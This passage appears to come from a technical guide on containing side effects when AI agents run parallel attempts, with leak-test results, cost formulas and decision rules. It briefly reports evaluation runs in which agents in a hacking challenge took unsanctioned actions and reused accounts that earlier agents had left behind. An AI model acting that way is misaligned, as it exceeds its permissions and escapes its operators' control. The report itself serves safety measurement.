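4. **Mislabel a tool on purpose.** If the operator labels the email tool as reversible, losing attempts' emails should appear in the sink. If none appear, the test can't detect this kind of leak.
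5. **Confirm that valid actions go out.** A system that blocks every email also leaks none, so the test has to include winning attempts whose emails should arrive exactly once.

Each request needs to carry the number of the attempt that made it. If a message has no room for the number, a separate test credential for each attempt identifies the attempt instead.

The way residue grows with n helps to locate its source:

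| Residue as n rises | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | Something that runs once per task, such as the selector's tests |
| Grows with n − 1 | Each losing attempt leaves one item |
| Grows with n | Every attempt leaves one, including the winner, as a set-up script might |
| Grows faster than n | The attempts affect each other, for example by retrying after they have used up a shared limit |

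The count of leaked effects should come from the sink and from inspecting the systems afterwards, because the software's own report may be wrong. In one test of Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensating actions fail. Atomix reported the outcome of all 600 transactions correctly with its residue tracking on, but with tracking off it reported 36 transactions as clean although they had left something behind.

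Operators should also test what happens when the releasing program stops partway through a release. Mohammadi and colleagues stopped it at four points, 50 times each, and found no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the program stopped before performing the action, the action never happened. A test that looked only for unwanted messages would have missed these lost actions. The trials were small and ran on a single machine.

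### What Atomix and other methods let through

In Atomix's main leak test, a workflow tried to send an email or web request that should never have gone out, because its transaction was about to be abandoned. The researchers ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for abandoning the transaction, and repeated the test with several methods, including the checkpoint replay and compensation described earlier.

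| Method | Tool failed | Attempt lost | Data had changed | Final check refused | Time ran out | Leaks in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix, holding the send | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix, email tool mislabelled | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Compensation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| No protection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

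All the methods delivered all 500 valid messages in a matching set of trials, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything.

Every entry is either 0 or 100. Checkpoint replay always leaked after a failed tool or a timeout, because it repeated the call, and never leaked in the other three situations. Its overall rate of 40% is therefore not the chance that any given send would leak. An operator who tested replay only by having the selector reject attempts would have found no leaks. On a live system, replay's leak rate would depend on how often tools fail or time out.

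Try-confirm-cancel and a method that combines locks with a log also leaked nothing in this test, because the researchers had written code to make both cover the email tool. In a second test, try-confirm-cancel covered only database rows, and emails leaked. Covering every tool can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

That second test varied the number of attempts and ran 200 trials at each setting. Methods that did not hold back email left these messages from losing attempts:

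| Attempts per trial | Losing attempts in 200 trials | Messages left without holding | Messages left with Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 16 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The counts exactly match one message per losing attempt. The paper reports them as leaks per 1,000 attempts, but at the highest setting that would mean three messages from every attempt, and each losing attempt had only one to send.

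The same test found no leftovers in memory, files or database rows with any of the methods. A leak test that checked only files and databases would have passed systems that sent an email from every losing attempt.

#### Errors in the adapters

A single wrong label caused the email tool's leaks, and the rest of Atomix worked as designed. A separate test introduced several kinds of error into the adapters and ran 200 trials with each. A wrong class label let 17 irreversible actions through, and a missing compensation left 35 unwanted effects, although Atomix raised an alert for these. The rate of 17 in 200 is far lower than the 300 in 500 above, so the damage from a wrong label depends heavily on the workload.

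Adapters can also give one resource two names, such as two paths to the same file. In 28 cases where two actions should have conflicted, Atomix converted the names to a standard form and caught every conflict. A version that compared the names as plain text missed 12. An operator can add this case to the test by having two attempts change the same record under different names.

Mohammadi and colleagues count a leak only if the adapter had classified the action before it took effect. They keep a separate log of cases in which a service acts before the adapter has recorded the call. Someone who receives an email from a discarded attempt sees no difference between the two, so operators should count both in their own tests.

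### Labels compared with confidence

Labelling every tool takes work, and the results above show that mistakes have serious consequences. An operator might prefer instead to let an agent act early whenever the system's confidence is high enough. *SPECMEM* compares the two approaches using a simulated agent that saves time by drafting its next tool call from the user's earlier calls and running it before the model confirms it.

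Each simulated stream contained 400 calls to 21 tools. Fourteen had irreversible effects, such as moving money or deleting data, and the other seven were safe. The draft always repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant something else, such as a different account. The researchers gave each unsafe tool a severity from 1 to 10. These are the averages over five streams:

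| Rule for running a draft early | Wrong irreversible actions | Correct irreversible actions run early | Total severity of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every draft | 124 | 41 | 800 |
| Run an unsafe tool only if the old request is at least 0.7 similar to the new one | 40 | 30 | 255 |
| Run only tools labelled as safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row follows from the rule, since a system that never runs an unsafe tool early can't run one early by mistake. The simulation is useful for showing how many correct calls the rule delays. About 41 correct calls to unsafe tools per stream had to wait for confirmation, while all of the roughly 214 calls to safe tools could still run early. The threshold let 30 of those 41 run early, but it also let through 40 wrong calls.

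A higher threshold doesn't reliably solve the problem. On queries from a real tool-calling benchmark, wrong drafts had similarities as high as 0.9995, and between 33% and 60% of wrong drafts would still have run at a threshold of 0.9. Two requests to transfer money can be nearly identical except for the recipient, the most important detail.

The same objection applies to letting one of several parallel attempts send its email because it scores well halfway through, although *SPECMEM* did not test this. The score measures the quality of the plan, and several attempts can score well at the same time, each with an email to send. The simulation also assumes that every label is correct, but Atomix's results with a mislabelled tool show that an operator can't rely on this.

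### What zero leaks in 500 trials can establish

A system that rarely leaks may not leak at all during a test. If the true leak rate is q and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in N trials is (1 − q)^N. This is about 2.5% when q is 0.74% and N is 500. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore give 0.74% as the highest leak rate compatible with seeing no leaks in 500 trials, using a standard 95% interval.

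The travel company runs eight attempts at each of its 1,000 trips a month, so it discards 7,000 attempts. At a leak rate of 0.74%, about 52 of those would send an unwanted message. With no leaks observed, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of trials, so the company would need about 3,700 trials without a leak to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

The 500 trials also cover five different situations, and only 100 trials involved an attempt that lost to another. With no leaks in those 100, the leak rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The test with varying numbers of attempts adds 5,200 losing attempts without a leak. If those were independent samples of ordinary use, the limit would be about 0.07%, but they all came from one controlled benchmark.

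In these tests, each method either always leaked in a given situation or never did, so another thousand runs of the same five situations would probably reveal little. Even 5,000 runs would not expose a cancellation link that takes effect when an attempt opens it, unless one of the tasks included such a link. After a few hundred clean trials, an operator is likely to learn more from testing new tools, tasks and kinds of failure than from repeating the same trials.

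### How the risk grows with the number of attempts

If each attempt has a chance q of leaking, independently of the others, all n avoid leaking with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

This counts any outside action that the operator hasn't approved, including one by the attempt that later wins. Replacing n with n − 1 counts only what losing attempts leave behind.

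| Leak rate per attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 8.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% | 49.5% | 74.5% |

At a leak rate q of 0.1% per attempt, a company that makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks a month should expect about eight leaks from its 8,000 attempts, even though the risk in any one task is small. The operator should therefore judge q by the number of attempts in a month as well as the number in one task.

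The last row uses the rate from the hacking challenge in which AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 57% chance of including at least one such action. This calculation, which is not AISI's own, shows how quickly the risk can grow as runs are added, but it doesn't reliably predict the risk for any particular system.

One reason is that the average combines models with very different rates. AISI reports that 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions used Sol, so the other nine used Mythos 5.

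| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance of at least one in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 25% |
| The other five models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | Unknown |

The five remaining models may not be safe either, because zero in 44 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 8%. The figure for Sol is based on a single run.

The runs were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. When one leak makes others more likely, leaks cluster. For the same average rate, more groups of ten runs then have no leak and some have several, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak. The average number of leaking runs is still nq, or about 0.8 in ten.

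The permissive set-up and faulty prompts described earlier probably raised the rate too. An operator needs a rate measured with the same model, tools and kind of task as the live system.

### Choosing the number of attempts

More attempts improve the chance that at least one succeeds, but each adds its own costs. Let B be the value of a completed task and p the chance that an attempt completes it. Let t be the computing cost of an attempt and e its external cost, meaning what its outside effects cost on average. The expected value of running n attempts is then

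B(1 − (1 − p)^n) − n(t + e)

The nth attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other n − 1 all fail, so it adds Bp(1 − p)^(n − 1). The operator should keep adding attempts as long as this is more than t + e.

Suppose a completed task is worth 100 dollars, an attempt succeeds 30% of the time and computing costs 1 dollar per attempt. These figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula. The tenth attempt then adds about 1.21 dollars and the eleventh about 0.85, so an operator who looks only at computing costs should stop at ten. External costs reduce that number quickly:

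| External cost per attempt | Best number of attempts | Value at that number | Value if the operator still runs ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $87.20 | $87.20 |
| $1 | 8 | $78.20 | $77.20 |
| $5 | 5 | $53.20 | $37.20 |
| $10 | 3 | $32.70 | −$12.80 |
| $25 | 1 | $4.00 | −$162.80 |

When the external cost e is 10 dollars, running ten attempts loses money even though it completes the task 97% of the time. Holding actions back can save more than the side effects cost, because it also makes more attempts worth running. If holding reduces e to zero, the best result rises from about 33 dollars to 87.

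The formula subtracts e for the winning attempt too. If the winner's outside actions are needed anyway, the operator can skip that subtraction. This raises every value by e but doesn't change the best number of attempts, as long as the operator runs at least one.

#### Putting a price on rare leaks

e can also include a rare but serious leak, counted as its probability multiplied by its cost. If one attempt in 1,000 causes 10,000 dollars of damage, e is 10 dollars and the best number of attempts falls from ten to three. If the operator's only evidence is a test of 500 trials with no such leaks, the true rate might be as high as 0.74%. At that rate e would be 74 dollars, and even a single attempt would cost more than it was worth.

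Like the harm term added to Fareed's formula earlier, this works only for harm that the operator can price and would pay for. Harm to strangers needs a strict rule instead.

#### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. But tasks differ in difficulty, and every attempt at an impossible task fails. Suppose half the tasks are impossible, and attempts at the other half succeed 60% of the time. The average success rate is still 30%, but with no external cost the best number of attempts is four instead of ten, because a task that has failed four times is probably impossible. With an external cost of 10 dollars, the best number is two instead of three.

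It also assumes that the selector picks a successful attempt whenever there is one. If it does so only 80% of the time, the operator can replace B with 0.8B, which lowers the best number of attempts from ten to nine when e is zero. If the selector can also choose a harmful plan, the calculation needs another term for that harm, which matters more as attempts become more varied.

Finally, the external harm may vary between attempts. The first hotel hold may inconvenience nobody, while the fifth may take the last room. A website may allow 1,000 requests but block the company after 1,500. When the harm varies like this, the operator should calculate the total at each n rather than multiply an average by n.

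#### Running attempts one after another

If a test immediately shows whether an attempt succeeded, the operator can run attempts in sequence and stop at the first success. With p at 30% and a limit of ten, the operator runs 3.2 attempts on average. At a total cost of 11 dollars per attempt, the expected value is about 61 dollars, compared with an expected loss of about 13 dollars for ten attempts in parallel.

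Running attempts in sequence takes longer. If each attempt takes ten minutes, the sequence takes 32 minutes on average and 100 at worst. A failed attempt can also change the conditions for the next one, for example by leaving one fewer hotel room, so the operator has to undo each failed attempt before starting another. Parallel attempts are usually worth the extra computing when their external side effects are negligible, but running attempts in sequence or in small groups is often better when those effects are serious.

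### A rule for an attempt that can't know whether it will win

The value formula applies to the operator, who chooses n before the attempts start. The agent running an attempt faces a different choice when it reaches an action with side effects outside the attempt. It doesn't know whether the selector will choose its attempt or, if the operator has isolated it properly, what the other attempts have done.

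Suppose the travel company has no system for holding actions, and each of eight attempts can pay 5 dollars for a fare lock. If the winning plan has a lock, the company saves 20 dollars by avoiding a later fare rise. An agent that considers only the case in which it wins will buy the lock, because 20 dollars is more than 5. The other seven attempts have the same instructions and are likely to do the same, in which case the company spends 40 dollars to save 20.

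Let b be the value the action adds to the final result and c its outside cost. If all n attempts take the action, the net value is b − nc, so telling every attempt to act is worthwhile only if b is greater than nc. An attempt with a 1 in n chance of winning can reach the same answer by comparing b/n with c. In this example, b/n is 2.50 dollars, half the price of a lock.

The operator can also let only some attempts act. How well this works depends on whether the winner can use a lock another attempt bought. If all eight attempts want the same flight, the winner can use any attempt's lock, but if each chooses a different flight, it can use only its own.

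| Rule, with b = $20, c = $5 and n = 8 | Any attempt's lock will do | Only the winner's lock counts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt acts | −$20 | −$20 |
| No attempt acts | $0 | $0 |
| Each attempt acts at random, at the best rate | $8.70 | $0, because the best rate is zero |
| One attempt, named in advance, acts | $15 | −$2.50 |
| The system acts once, after the selection | $15 | $15 |

These results assume that every attempt is equally likely to win, that buying a lock doesn't affect which attempt wins, and that the fare is still available afterwards.

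The random rule works as follows when any lock will do. If each attempt acts with probability x, the company gets the benefit unless nobody acts, so the expected value is b(1 − (1 − x)^n) − ncx. One more attempt's action helps only if the other n − 1 have not acted. At the best rate, this benefit just equals the cost:

b(1 − x)^(n − 1) = c, which gives x = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

For the fare lock, x is about 18%. At that value, the company buys 1.4 locks on average but buys none in about one case in five. Naming one attempt in advance prevents both the extra purchases and the missed ones, so it is worth $15 instead of $8.70.

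When the attempts choose different flights, the named attempt has only a 1 in 8 chance of being selected. Its lock costs 5 dollars and saves 2.50 on average, so waiting for the selection is the only rule in the table that makes money. Waiting is also better when b is greater than nc. For example, if the lock saved 50 dollars, eight locks would leave the company 10 dollars ahead, but a single lock after the selection would leave it 45 ahead.

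Waiting can lose its advantage if the opportunity may disappear. Suppose the fare rises before the selection half the time, and the system buys a lock only if the old fare is still available. Waiting is then worth 7.50 dollars on average. If all the attempts want the same flight, the company should have one of them, or a separate program, buy the lock at the start, which is worth 15 dollars on average. If they want different flights, waiting is still the best of these rules.

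#### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists study a similar problem called imperfect recall, in which a decision-maker can forget what it knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the example of an absent-minded driver. The driver has to take the second of two identical-looking exits to get home, but when he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

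In a common version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and missing both is worth 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. If he continues with probability x at each exit, his average payoff is x² + 4x(1 − x), the formula in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026). This average is highest, at about 1.33, when x is 2/3.

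Random choice helps because the driver has to use one rule at both exits. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that only a decision-maker with this kind of absent-mindedness may need to randomise, since any other always has a best plan that involves no chance. Eight attempts with identical instructions are in a similar position, because the operator can't tell one to act and seven to wait without some way of distinguishing them. In both cases, it makes sense to judge a rule by adding up its effects everywhere it applies.

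A system can be designed to forget. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the example of a driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error but may not store information about the driver. Isolated attempts similarly lack information by design, because the separation that stops them interfering with each other also hides what the others have done.

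The comparison is imperfect because the driver passes his exits one after the other, while parallel attempts act at about the same time and may differ by chance. An operator can also number the attempts, which the driver can't do with his exits, and choose one to act. Randomising is therefore needed only if the attempts can't receive different instructions.

Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the driver's best plan before setting out can conflict with what seems best once he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but don't contradict each other. An operator can avoid the issue by choosing the rule before the attempts start and enforcing it in the adapters, so no attempt has to work out its own chance of winning.
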